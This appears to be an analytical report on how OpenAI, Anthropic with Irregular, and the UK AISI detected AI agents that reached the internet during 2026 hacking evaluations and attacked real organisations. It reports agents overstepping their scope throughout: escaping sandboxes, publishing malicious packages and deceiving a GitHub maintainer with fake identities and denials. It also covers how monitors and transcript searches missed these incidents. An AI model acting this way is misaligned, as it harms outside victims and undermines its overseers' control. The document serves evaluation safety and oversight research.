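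| 8 July: internet access and board return | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing | 11 | No alert |

For 40 of the 54 days from 26 May, about three quarters of the delay, OpenAI's staff had noticed a signal but had not decided to stop. For the first 32 days, one team had seen the board and the internet access. For the next 8, on-call staff had also traced the board to an ExploitGym run. The repair and restart took 3 days, and in the last 11 no alert reached anyone.

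The hand-over from training to evaluation was especially poor. The earliest notes and the first internet access came from training, and the attack came from an evaluation that used the same server and a model trained while the board was up. The model carried its habits from training into the evaluation, but what staff had learned about those habits did not reach the people who decided whether the evaluation was safe to run.

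The last 11 days still deserve more weight than their length suggests, because the whole attack on Hugging Face happened then. OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That seems plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, though OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident it already understood. A page would also have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did on 27 June, when they correctly traced an alert but the run continued.

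### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI's explanation is partly organisational. Its report says that agents can behave in new ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising this behaviour may require several specialist teams. This fits the events quite well, since an alignment researcher might see a message board as a form of cheating and a security engineer might see a compromised server, without either treating what they saw as a group of agents learning to escape. OpenAI has since begun to define which behaviours staff must escalate and who can stop a run.

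The report's security lessons are mostly about technical controls. OpenAI concludes that no single control should be fully trusted, and that prevention, detection and response should each have several independent safeguards. The agents' access to the monitoring tool's credentials on 19 July supports this conclusion. But more safeguards would not have helped much on 27 June, when detection had worked and the problem was the decision that followed.

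OpenAI has also been inconsistent about how much blame it accepts. The technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post published the same day says they "should have". The blog post also says that weaknesses in escalating early warnings contributed to the incident.

Outside critics find the appeal to hindsight unconvincing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Jake Williams, a researcher at the security firm Hunter Strategy, asked why OpenAI was not already monitoring the tests if it had signs that agents were attacking Artifactory. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, called the monitoring inadequate and pointed out that OpenAI had not published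 the prompt it gave the agents. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how clearly OpenAI defined the task's scope.

Williams's question is hard for OpenAI to answer. The leaders did not know about the board, which may explain the narrow repair of 5 July, but it does not explain why the people who did know kept the tests running without closer supervision. OpenAI also had the technology, since it already used reasoning monitors on many training runs and on most internal coding. Adapting them to tests in which hacking is the assignment would have taken work, and the extra computing would have cost money, but after 27 June there was a specific evaluation to monitor, on a specific server.

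The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and that the attack was entirely foreseeable. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint also says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. That number may include cases the company discovered later, so it does not by itself show what OpenAI knew in early July.

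OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also pointed to its technical report, the independent review and its notices to affected organisations. In the technical report, OpenAI had called the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

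By July, it was not new for agents stuck on impossible tasks to leave each other messages, which they had done since 12 May, or to reach the internet through Artifactory, which they had done since 26 May. OpenAI restarted the evaluation with the same kind of tasks, a shared package server and no monitor on the agents' reasoning. Even so, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" goes too far if it means that OpenAI should have predicted this specific attack on this company.

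Nobody outside OpenAI has yet been able to check who told whom. METR's review did not cover the incidents in training or OpenAI's own response. California subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and the complaint alleges that the state received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

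## Anthropic and Irregular, January to July 2026: a misunderstanding about internet access

OpenAI's statement of 21 July about the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for agents that had reached the internet. It found that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, beginning in April, and it later found a fourth case from January. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had forced their way out of their sandboxes, the models in Anthropic's tests already had internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests appears to have noticed anything until July.

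### The arrangement

That company was Irregular, a security firm that tests unreleased models for several large developers. Irregular built the practice networks, which contained fictional companies and hidden flags. Anthropic wrote the prompt and, at least in the January case, ran the agent through its own harness, the software that passes tool calls between a model and the machines. The models had their usual safety training but no cyber classifiers.

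Anthropic's prompt told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic's July report describes the cause as both a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and a "misconfiguration". A misunderstanding would mean that the companies had different ideas of how the test was supposed to work, while a misconfiguration would mean that they agreed and somebody got a setting wrong. Anthropic adds that neither company knew the machines had internet access. A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* also uses the word "misunderstanding" and notes that the models did not "escape".

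Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was "unintentionally made available". Like AISI, it argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access. Perhaps Irregular allowed access in some tests on purpose and the setting ended up in others, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular says so.

There was also more than one open path. Opus 4.7's container had direct internet access, the internal research model could get out only through the practice targets, and Mythos 5 used credentials it found inside the task. Testing only whether the agent's own machine could load a web page would have exposed the Opus 4.7 fault but could have missed the others. Anthropic therefore recommends checking all access paths before a test begins.

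### The four incidents

In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its test target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to abort, but an error in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. After trying to give up seven more times, it explored its surroundings and found a machine belonging to a third party. There it gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process.

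Eight attempts to stop are about as simple a warning sign as a live monitor could detect. A rule that paged someone whenever an abort command failed would have required no understanding of hacking or the task scope.

Opus 4.7 attacked one real company in four runs of the same test. Its task was to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model worked on the right target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then found a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded its user records, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. It stopped when the company's server no longer responded. In all four runs the model recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

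In its single run of 1,881 actions, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. It had spent hundreds of actions looking for an email provider, a phone number and money to pay for one so that it could get a PyPI account. The package was public for less than an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic said it believed that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

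The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, also had a single run. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The model searched for the target elsewhere and tested whether the internet it had found was real, but concluded it was a complete replica. It scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's systems. Later it saw the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

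This last run ended as it did partly by luck. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from the point where the model had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, though it might have stopped later in some of the others. In another experiment, Anthropic told the model it could end the task if the environment had failed, and gave it a command to do so. The model then gave up every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

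No person ended any of the seven runs. They ended because a server stopped responding, a session timed out, a token budget ran out or, in one case, the model stopped on its own. Two of the incidents began when the practice target went down. A routine check that the target was still running could have raised an alarm before the model left the test.

### How long a live monitor would have had

The runs were long enough for somebody to intervene, but the time available varied by incident. Anthropic has published numbered timelines for three of the runs, which let readers count the actions between a model's first use of the internet and the first serious harm. The last column converts these counts to time, assuming a run took 10 to 34 hours and its actions were evenly spaced.

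| Run | First use of the internet | First serious harm | Actions between | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Action 30 | Package published, about action 1,395 | 1,365 | 7 to 25 hours |
| Internal research model | By action 597 | Break-in begins, action 772 | 175 | 1 to 4½ hours |
| Opus 4.7, the run studied most closely | Action 1,816 | Download of users' addresses, action 1,841 | 25 | 7 to 25 minutes |

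These times are rough. The time given for the research model is probably too long, because the model had spent about a day on its first 486 actions. If the whole run took at most 34 hours, the 175 actions took about two hours or less.

Staff could have received an alert about Mythos 5, discussed it and still stopped the run before the model published the package. Around action 82, about 1,300 actions before publishing, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated.

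The Opus 4.7 run left almost no time for a human decision. OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July to begin stopping the runs, and at that pace the users' data would have been gone long before anyone acted. Only a monitor that automatically blocked the tool call or suspended the run could have protected the data. A slower alert might still have prevented some of the other three attacks on the same company if the four runs were not all simultaneous, but Anthropic does not say whether they were.

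One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that a second model would have had a good chance of understanding what was happening. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, without the history of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled its evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The researchers concluded that the model's own history had biased its reading of the evidence. In July, they had written that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise because the models believed those systems were part of it. They now thought they had relied too much on the models' own statements.

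The 79% is not a monitor's catch rate, however. Anthropic does not report how often the copies would mistake a simulated system for a real one, and a monitor that often made this mistake would interrupt many harmless tests. Anthropic has since tested actual monitors on the transcripts, with mixed results.

### A search of one day after a delay of three months

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after seeing transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified the Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and research-model incidents. It told Irregular and two of the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July, but had still not managed to reach the third when it published its report on 30 July.

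Anthropic gives only the month, April, for the earliest of these incidents, so it happened between 85 and 114 days before 24 July. Anthropic found the January incident in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed, so that incident went undetected for between 182 and 242 days.

Anthropic took about a day to find the three incidents once it started looking. They had gone undetected until then because nobody had looked. No logs were missing, and no agent had hidden its actions. At OpenAI, staff had seen warnings and misjudged them or failed to pass them on. In this case there seems to have been no alert, so better training for on-call staff would have made no difference.

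The victims learned nothing until 27 July at the earliest, so the delay was slightly longer for them. An organisation that lost credentials in April went at least 88 days without knowing it should replace them. Three of those days, including a weekend, fell between Anthropic's discovery and its first notices. Anthropic does not explain that interval, but it may have needed time to work out whom to contact.

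Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the break-ins on its own. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had probably missed several break-ins. During its attack, the model found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Irregular also writes that different models targeted the domain a limited number of times, and that the site lacked several common security practices.

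PyPI's security systems, the first defences to react in any of the four incidents, automatically removed Mythos 5's package. This limited the damage but did not help Anthropic detect the incident sooner, because PyPI had no obvious reason to connect the package with an AI test. Anthropic eventually told PyPI where the package had come from. A developer therefore can't count on outsiders to report its agents, even when the outsiders' defences work.

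### Who was supposed to check

Five duties could have prevented the incidents or shortened them. The table sets out what each company has published about them.

| Duty | Anthropic's account | Irregular's account | What neither states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify isolation | Neither company knew of the open path. Careful validation beforehand would have helped. | Internet access was enabled by mistake. | Who had to test the connection, and whether anyone did |
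| State the task scope | Its prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag. | The model's instructions named the target and its internal addresses. | Who approved the final wording |
| Watch the network | Live monitoring of evaluation logs would have helped. Both companies could have reviewed network logs better. | It reviewed all relevant logs after the problem came to light. | Who was responsible for watching during a run |
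| Read transcripts | Both companies could have reviewed them more thoroughly. | It is greatly expanding its manual review. | What share anyone read at the time |
| Alert the other party | It told Irregular on 27 July. | It calls for clearer ways to coordinate and share information. | Whether the companies had agreed on a procedure |

Neither company says that the other failed to do its part of an agreed division of work. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions together with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings", which suggests that the two companies had no adequate shared description before. Without one, each could have assumed that the other had checked the connection.

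Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a good way to repair a process, but outsiders can't tell from it which company neglected what. Irregular attributes the clash of names to human error, and CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the firm gives few details of its repairs. In September Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's employees. The investigation could clarify Anthropic's role, but Anthropic does not mention similar access to Irregular's staff.

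Verifying isolation probably took the least effort of the five duties. Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or one in 23,500. A reviewer who read the first 1,800 actions of the Opus 4.7 run would have found a model attacking the correct target. But the connection was open whether or not a model used it, so a tester who tried to reach an outside address from every machine in an affected test could have found the fault before the first run.

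Time pressure may explain why nobody did this. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations across several models and usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish. With a 48-hour deadline, reviewers who wait for the complete transcript of a 34-hour run have 14 hours left to read it and all the others. The short deadline is a reason to have software read transcripts as the models produce them, but it doesn't justify skipping a connection test that takes minutes.

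### Where the two accounts differ

The companies describe the instructions differently. Anthropic writes that none of its four prompts stated which systems were in scope. Irregular says that in the test with the clashing name, the model received the target's name and internal addresses. It adds that some models attacked the real domain "despite receiving no such instructions".

Both descriptions can be accurate. A model given an address knows where the target is, but it hasn't been told to leave everything else alone. In a capture-the-flag task the model is supposed to search widely, and these models had been told that nothing outside the simulation existed. After Opus 4.7 failed at the given addresses, it treated the target's name as a reason to attack the real company. Irregular's point weakens the excuse that the model didn't know where to look, but it doesn't show that anyone had set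 a boundary.

Anthropic wrote in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented the models from going onto the internet. Its later experiments only partly support this. Researchers replayed Mythos 5's transcript from points near its harmful actions and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had read the reminder three turns earlier.

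Opus 4.7 responded more strongly to signs that it lacked permission. In unmodified replays, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, nearly all of it read-only. A forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. However, the researchers placed these warnings close to the decision, whereas a sentence in the original prompt would have appeared about 1,800 actions before Opus 4.7 found the company. Testers who rely on a written scope should probably repeat it during the run, and should also block the network.

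The companies' accounts also differ on how many tests were at fault. Irregular says the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, and the January incident came from another challenge in the same environment. Irregular may mean only the test with the clashing name, since it says its account deals mainly with that one. That would make its statement consistent with Anthropic's, but would leave three of the four incidents unexplained.

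All four incidents involved internet access, but only Opus 4.7's attack depended on the fictional company's name. Choosing a different name would have protected the company it attacked, but would not have prevented Mythos 5's package, the research model's scan or the January break-in.

Irregular's explanation for the name is not very reassuring either. It normally checks that a fictional name does not belong to an existing company or website, but says it missed this domain because it was not widely known. A domain registry lookup would find an obscure domain as easily as a famous one, so the check was probably some kind of web search. Irregular now recommends repeating the check before each run, since someone can register a matching domain after the test is built.

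### OpenAI and the other customers

Irregular says the incident with the clashing name involved "a few of our customers". OpenAI was one of them. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular notified it on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular. OpenAI's models had also been told they had no internet access. In one test, the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and a model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular had found no impact beyond that site's own data, but its audit was unfinished. It paused the evaluations, and OpenAI published its account on 4 August.

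OpenAI does not give the date of the run, so outsiders cannot calculate the detection delay. It also does not name the model. CyberScoop lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's notice mentions that model only in connection with a separate incident at AISI. The notice establishes that OpenAI learned of the break-in from its partner, Irregular. OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face had prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic then alerted Irregular, which told OpenAI about a second website that one of OpenAI's models had attacked.

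Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Irregular had mistakenly allowed internet access, and that Meta's model had then broken into a real company whose website used the fictional target's name. Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta, questioning its sandboxing and its real-time anomaly detection.

Google's case became public last. Its Gemini model had entered the protected systems of three companies during an Irregular test in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). In one run it guessed passwords, and in two others it used credentials it had found in public repositories. Google says the model stopped each time after determining that the systems belonged to real companies, and caused no damage. According to press reports quoted by Willison, Google knew of the break-ins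 in July but disclosed them only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google confirmed them on 18 September.

Irregular had tested models from four developers, and any of these developers could have asked for proof that the test machines were offline. None has reported finding the open connection before Anthropic's search in July. Using the same evaluator saved each developer from building its own tests, but it also exposed all four to the same unchecked setting.

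## The UK AI Security Institute, July 2026: open internet access and no monitor built for the test

Unlike Irregular, whose agents had internet access by mistake, AISI gave its agents access deliberately. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one AISI hacking test used this access to target real people and organisations. AISI noticed after about three days, sooner than either OpenAI or Anthropic had, and then stopped every run within an hour.

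### The test

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026) describes them as two versions of a range named "Doing Life". In the first, the agent starts inside the target network, while in the second, which is harder, it must find its own way in. Each agent worked alone in a virtual machine until it solved the challenge or used up its budget.

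AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. The developers' cyber classifiers were off. Agents had internet access so they could download tools. AISI could have installed a fixed set of tools instead, but the selection might have hinted at the intended solution or made a model look weaker than it was.

This is a good reason to let agents read and download, but not to let them open accounts, post on websites and send messages. Both ranges were also solvable without the internet. AISI already used finer network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges.

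Nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they must not do on the internet, according to AISI's technical report as quoted by Out-Law, a legal news service. In several runs on the harder range, the prompt also mistakenly put the real entry point out of scope, so agents could not finish the task without breaking the prompt's rules. AISI doesn't think this error fully explains why agents went out of scope, because some did so even with the correct instructions.

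### What the agents did

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. Most of the 19 were part of a sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Its run lasted 34.5 hours, according to a timeline that Willison reproduces from the technical report.

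That agent searched the code-sharing site GitHub for words related to its scenario. It found an unrelated public project and mistook it for part of the challenge. The agent then submitted a code change containing malware and used a second fake identity to vouch for it. It also sent deceptive messages to the project's maintainers and planted instructions for AI coding assistants to pick up.

A GitHub user who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated container, which briefly gave the agent access to the container. The user warned publicly that the code contained malware. The agent denied this, and replaced the malware with a new variant while claiming to have corrected an honest mistake, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

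The project's human maintainer rejected the code. GitHub's sign-up checks and its hold on first-time contributors had also slowed the agent. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. A less careful maintainer could have accepted the change before AISI knew about it.

Agents in separate runs also found one another, as they had at OpenAI, but through a public website. One agent left an access token in a public file, and later agents found it and used the account. According to Pignati, one of them wrote rules for sharing the account, including leaving some of the usage quota for others. AISI's virtual machines kept the runs apart inside its own systems, but every agent could read and write on GitHub.

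### Three days to an alert, one hour to contain it

AISI dates the first unsanctioned activity to Saturday 25 July, while the AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* gives 26 July. The alert came on the morning of Tuesday 28 July, so by AISI's date the agents had been acting out of scope for between 54 and 84 hours. Even by the later date, detection took more than a day.

AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code change on GitHub. AISI declared an incident, and within an hour of the alert it had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. It also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

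That hour was less than 2% of the time from the first action to containment. Responding twice as fast would have saved AISI 30 minutes, while an alert on the first day would have saved about two days.

OpenAI's staff had taken five and a half hours to begin stopping their runs. AISI may have been faster partly because its evidence was less ambiguous. Malware in a stranger's public project, unlike a port sweep, cannot be mistaken for a normal part of a hacking test. AISI also ran the test itself, so it had both the network logs and the transcripts and could switch off the machines without anyone else's permission. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July may also have helped, since staff who had read it would have more readily believed that an agent had gone rogue.

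AISI had four days after the same statement to reconsider its own test before the first out-of-scope action. But OpenAI's agents had broken out of their isolation, while AISI's agents had open internet access and did not need to break out of anything. If AISI staff had checked their sandboxes, they would have found them sound.

The GitHub user almost certainly recognised the malware before AISI did. The user's public warning came during the agent's run, and the agent then had time to post a denial, arrange a supporting comment and try again, whereas AISI ended all runs within an hour of its own alert. But the user had no obvious reason to connect the code with a British government test, so the warning did not reach anyone who could stop the agent.

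### Why the monitor noticed Tor and not GitHub

A general network monitor compares traffic with what is normal for an organisation's machines. Research systems rarely have a reason to use Tor, so a simple rule can flag Tor traffic without any knowledge of the test. Connections to GitHub are routine, and they were permitted in this test because agents needed to fetch tools.

The traffic was almost certainly encrypted, so a tool download and a malicious code change would both have appeared in a network log as connections to GitHub. The volume and direction of the data may differ, but agents also upload harmless data. To tell the two apart, a monitor needs either the tool calls or the content of the traffic, and a statement of what the agent is allowed to do on GitHub.

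The alert therefore depended on the agent using Tor, which it did because GitHub restricted some of its access. If GitHub had been more permissive, the agent might have had no reason to use Tor, and the run could have continued until it exhausted its budget. The alert also lagged behind the Tor traffic that triggered it. iTnews and Pignati both place the agent's use of Tor at the sign-up stage, before it could submit any code, yet the malicious change was already online when staff found it. AISI says its general monitoring detected the traffic "after the fact".

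The Tor alert led staff to one run. To find the other nine, AISI had to go through all 122 transcripts, which contained more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run.

Even a small amount of reading during the test would probably have revealed the problem. If a reviewer had picked six of Mythos 5's 43 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the nine bad runs would have been about 78%:

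1 − (34/43 · 33/42 · 32/41 · 31/40 · 30/39 · 29/38) ≈ 0.78

A sample of this size would have been almost useless at Irregular because incidents there were so rare. At AISI it would have worked well if the reviewer had read far enough into each run. A crude monitor in the right place would have missed some of the bad runs but still caught enough to raise the alarm.

### What a monitor with the task scope could have flagged

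In principle, a live monitor could have flagged all 19 actions, each of which AISI classed as going beyond the bounds of the test on the live internet. AISI identified them afterwards by scanning and reading transcripts. A monitor following those transcripts as the agents produced them would have had the same evidence, but it would also have needed a rule that applied to each action. The table covers the four main kinds of behaviour that AISI describes.

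| Behaviour | What a general network log shows | Rule under which a monitor could flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Offering malicious code to a real project | Traffic to GitHub | Do not change or submit code on outside sites |
| Deceiving and contacting real people | Traffic to GitHub, email and file-transfer services | Do not open accounts or contact anyone |
| Planting instructions for other AI systems | Traffic to GitHub | Do not post on outside sites |
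| Leaving messages and accounts for other agents | Traffic to GitHub | Do not post, and do not use credentials found outside the range |

A simple rule that lets agents read and download but not post, sign up, log in or send messages would cover all four. A blocking monitor could apply the rule to each tool call without having to assess the agent's intent.

An alarm that went off as soon as an agent began investigating an outside project would be much less useful. AISI researchers later built 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how often models would attack an unrelated third party. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that all eight models tested frequently investigated third parties. Mythos 5 then tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. In the researchers' sequence of stages, creating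 a fake identity is the first step with effects outside the test. An alarm at that step would not go off for the many agents that only investigate, but it would still go off before an agent tried to deliver malicious code.

On 25 July AISI had no such rule to give a monitor. If staff had copied the task scope from the prompt, the monitor's instructions would have contained the same mistakes. In the misconfigured runs, the monitor would have treated the intended way into the range as a violation, and its instructions would not have covered fake identities or messages to strangers.

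The agent's own account of the situation was unreliable as well. When a long run nears the limit of how much text a model can handle, the software has a model write a summary, and the agent continues from that. In the Mythos 5 run, the summary referred to real people as "personas" and to parts of the real internet as simulated. The agent could therefore treat a suspicion from early in the run as fact a few steps later.

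Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much this mattered by rewriting the summary in neutral terms and adding evidence that the maintainer was real. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation. With 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25.

Mythos 5 did better when questioned separately, but it needed about four clarifications before it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm real people. Before that, it often argued that the maintainer was simulated, sometimes because the date was 2026, even though Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. A monitor built on the same model could make the same error if it had only the agent's summary and no separate description of the test's scope.

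A monitor also could not rely on the agent to state that it was doing harm. In the trials where models continued the attack, they reasoned explicitly about harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. A monitor that looked only for such statements would have missed at least 43% of each model's attacking runs, though the tool calls in those runs would still have contained the fake accounts and the malware.

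### AISI's diagnosis

AISI traces the incident to several causes, including a persistent agent, a difficult task and the faulty prompts. Two were AISI's own decisions about supervision. It had no monitor built to watch the evaluation live, and it had accepted open internet access when models were weaker. AISI writes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

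AISI had assessed the risk of a type of test, then relied on that assessment when it ran later models. The test became dangerous without any change to its settings. Security reviewers can easily overlook a standing permission like this internet access, because they tend to look for faults and the access was working as intended.

AISI had relevant expertise. In April, according to its blog, an agent inside one of its sandboxes worked out which organisation it was in and who one of its operators was. On 21 July AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. On 23 July, two days before the unsanctioned actions began, it published lessons from stress-testing AI companies' internal monitors. AISI was helping developers find weaknesses in their monitors, but its own cyber ranges had no live monitor.

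AISI says the behaviour went further than it had anticipated. Willison thinks agents with open internet access and no classifiers were bound to start attacking real targets, and calls the outcome "entirely unsurprising". The cheating results partly support him. They gave AISI good reason to expect agents to break the rules, but much less reason to expect one to invent several people and write to a maintainer. A monitor for unauthorised posting would have caught that too, without AISI having to predict it.

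### Why AISI says this was not a sandbox escape

AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. The virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out or attack those systems in any of the 122 runs. The agents reached GitHub over a connection AISI had provided.

The description is accurate but covers only the protection of AISI's own machines. Willison looked at network access and was surprised that AISI ran the agents "without any form of network sandboxing at all". For the maintainer who received the malware, it made no difference whether the agent had broken out or had permission to go online.

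A monitor that watched only the sandbox boundary would have reported 122 clean runs, because the agents never tried to gain control of the host machine or open a forbidden connection. Such a monitor could have been useful at OpenAI, where agents took over a shared server to reach the internet. At AISI, the agents went out of scope through permitted connections, so a monitor would have had to examine how they used those connections.

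AISI (2026) has since concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and resumed most testing around 1 October with live monitoring and tighter internet controls, as it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

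## Searching old logs, July to October 2026: what the first reviews missed

AISI could read every relevant transcript because it knew which runs had internet access, which were all 122 runs of one test. Anthropic and OpenAI had no such list. They had logs from many tests and from training, so they first had to decide which runs might contain a breach. However carefully they read those runs, they would miss any breach in a run they had left out.

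### The January transcripts

In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose any incidents quickly, it used what it calls an agentic search, in which AI agents choose which records to open and what to look for, rather than applying the same rule to every file as a fixed program would. The search found three of the four incidents but missed a set of transcripts from other runs that had internet access, including the January run of Claude Opus 4.6.

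Anthropic noticed the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for the outside investigation therefore helped uncover an incident before the investigators had reported anything.

Anthropic has not explained why the July search missed these runs. One likely weakness is that the search relied on the company's beliefs about which machines had been online, which had been wrong for months. But by 24 July, Anthropic knew that three scenarios built by Irregular had been open to the internet. A search of everything Irregular had built, regardless of its intended settings, would probably have found the January run too.

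Anthropic audited two benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, with particular care because it understood that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a CyberGym evaluation. OpenAI and METR both name ExploitGym instead. The mix-up probably did little harm, but none of Anthropic's own incidents occurred in CyberGym or ExploitBench.

Searching fast was still the better choice, because waiting for a complete search would have left the affected companies unaware for weeks longer that a model had taken their credentials. The report of 30 July is easier to criticise, because it gave an exact number of runs, 141,006, and dated the earliest incidents to April, with only a general note that details might change. Readers could not tell that the figure covered only the runs Anthropic had thought to check, and that more runs were at risk.

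### From 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million

After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched nearly everything it could instead of trying to list the runs that could have gone wrong. The new search covered about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. It included all transcripts from the Frontier Red Team (the group that published the July report), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, reinforcement learning environments, and logs of subagents (agents started by another agent).

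A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

Anthropic had already found all four cases before it scanned the 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gets this order wrong by describing the scan as necessary to find them. The scan found no more cases, and the value of that result depends on how many breaches each step could have missed.

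Some breaches may never have been in the set of transcripts searched. Anthropic included "many" non-hacking evaluations, which presumably means not all of them, and it says only that it "generally" stores the records of benchmark tests. The first pass then discarded about 472 million transcripts, and Anthropic has not published the exact rule it used. If an agent started a program that made its own connections, its transcript may contain no outside address for a search to find.

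It would be hard to check the discarded transcripts by sampling. Suppose that Claude read n of them at random, never overlooked a breach and found none. The highest breach rate p that is still reasonably consistent with this result (at 95% confidence) satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With a sample of 100,000, p is about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, as many as 14,000 of the 472 million transcripts could be bad.

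Claude's review of the other 9.2 million transcripts had a different problem, the number of false alarms it could raise. If it wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, people would have had to check about 9,200 of them. At the spring's pace of 50 a week, that would take three and a half years. A reviewer working at this scale therefore has to be strict about what it passes on, which makes it miss more real cases. Anthropic does not say how many cases Claude passed on to people.

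Anthropic also tested its regular offline monitor, a Claude reviewer, on the Mythos 5 run and found that it would probably have missed the incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The reviewer in the wide search did find that run, so Anthropic may have given it better instructions.

Finding the four known incidents again is only a weak test, though. If the whole search catches a share r of incidents, it finds all four with probability r⁴. That probability is about 5% when r is 47%, so the result rules out only catch rates below roughly one half. The calculation also assumes the four are typical, but Anthropic already knew what they looked like and could design the search around them.

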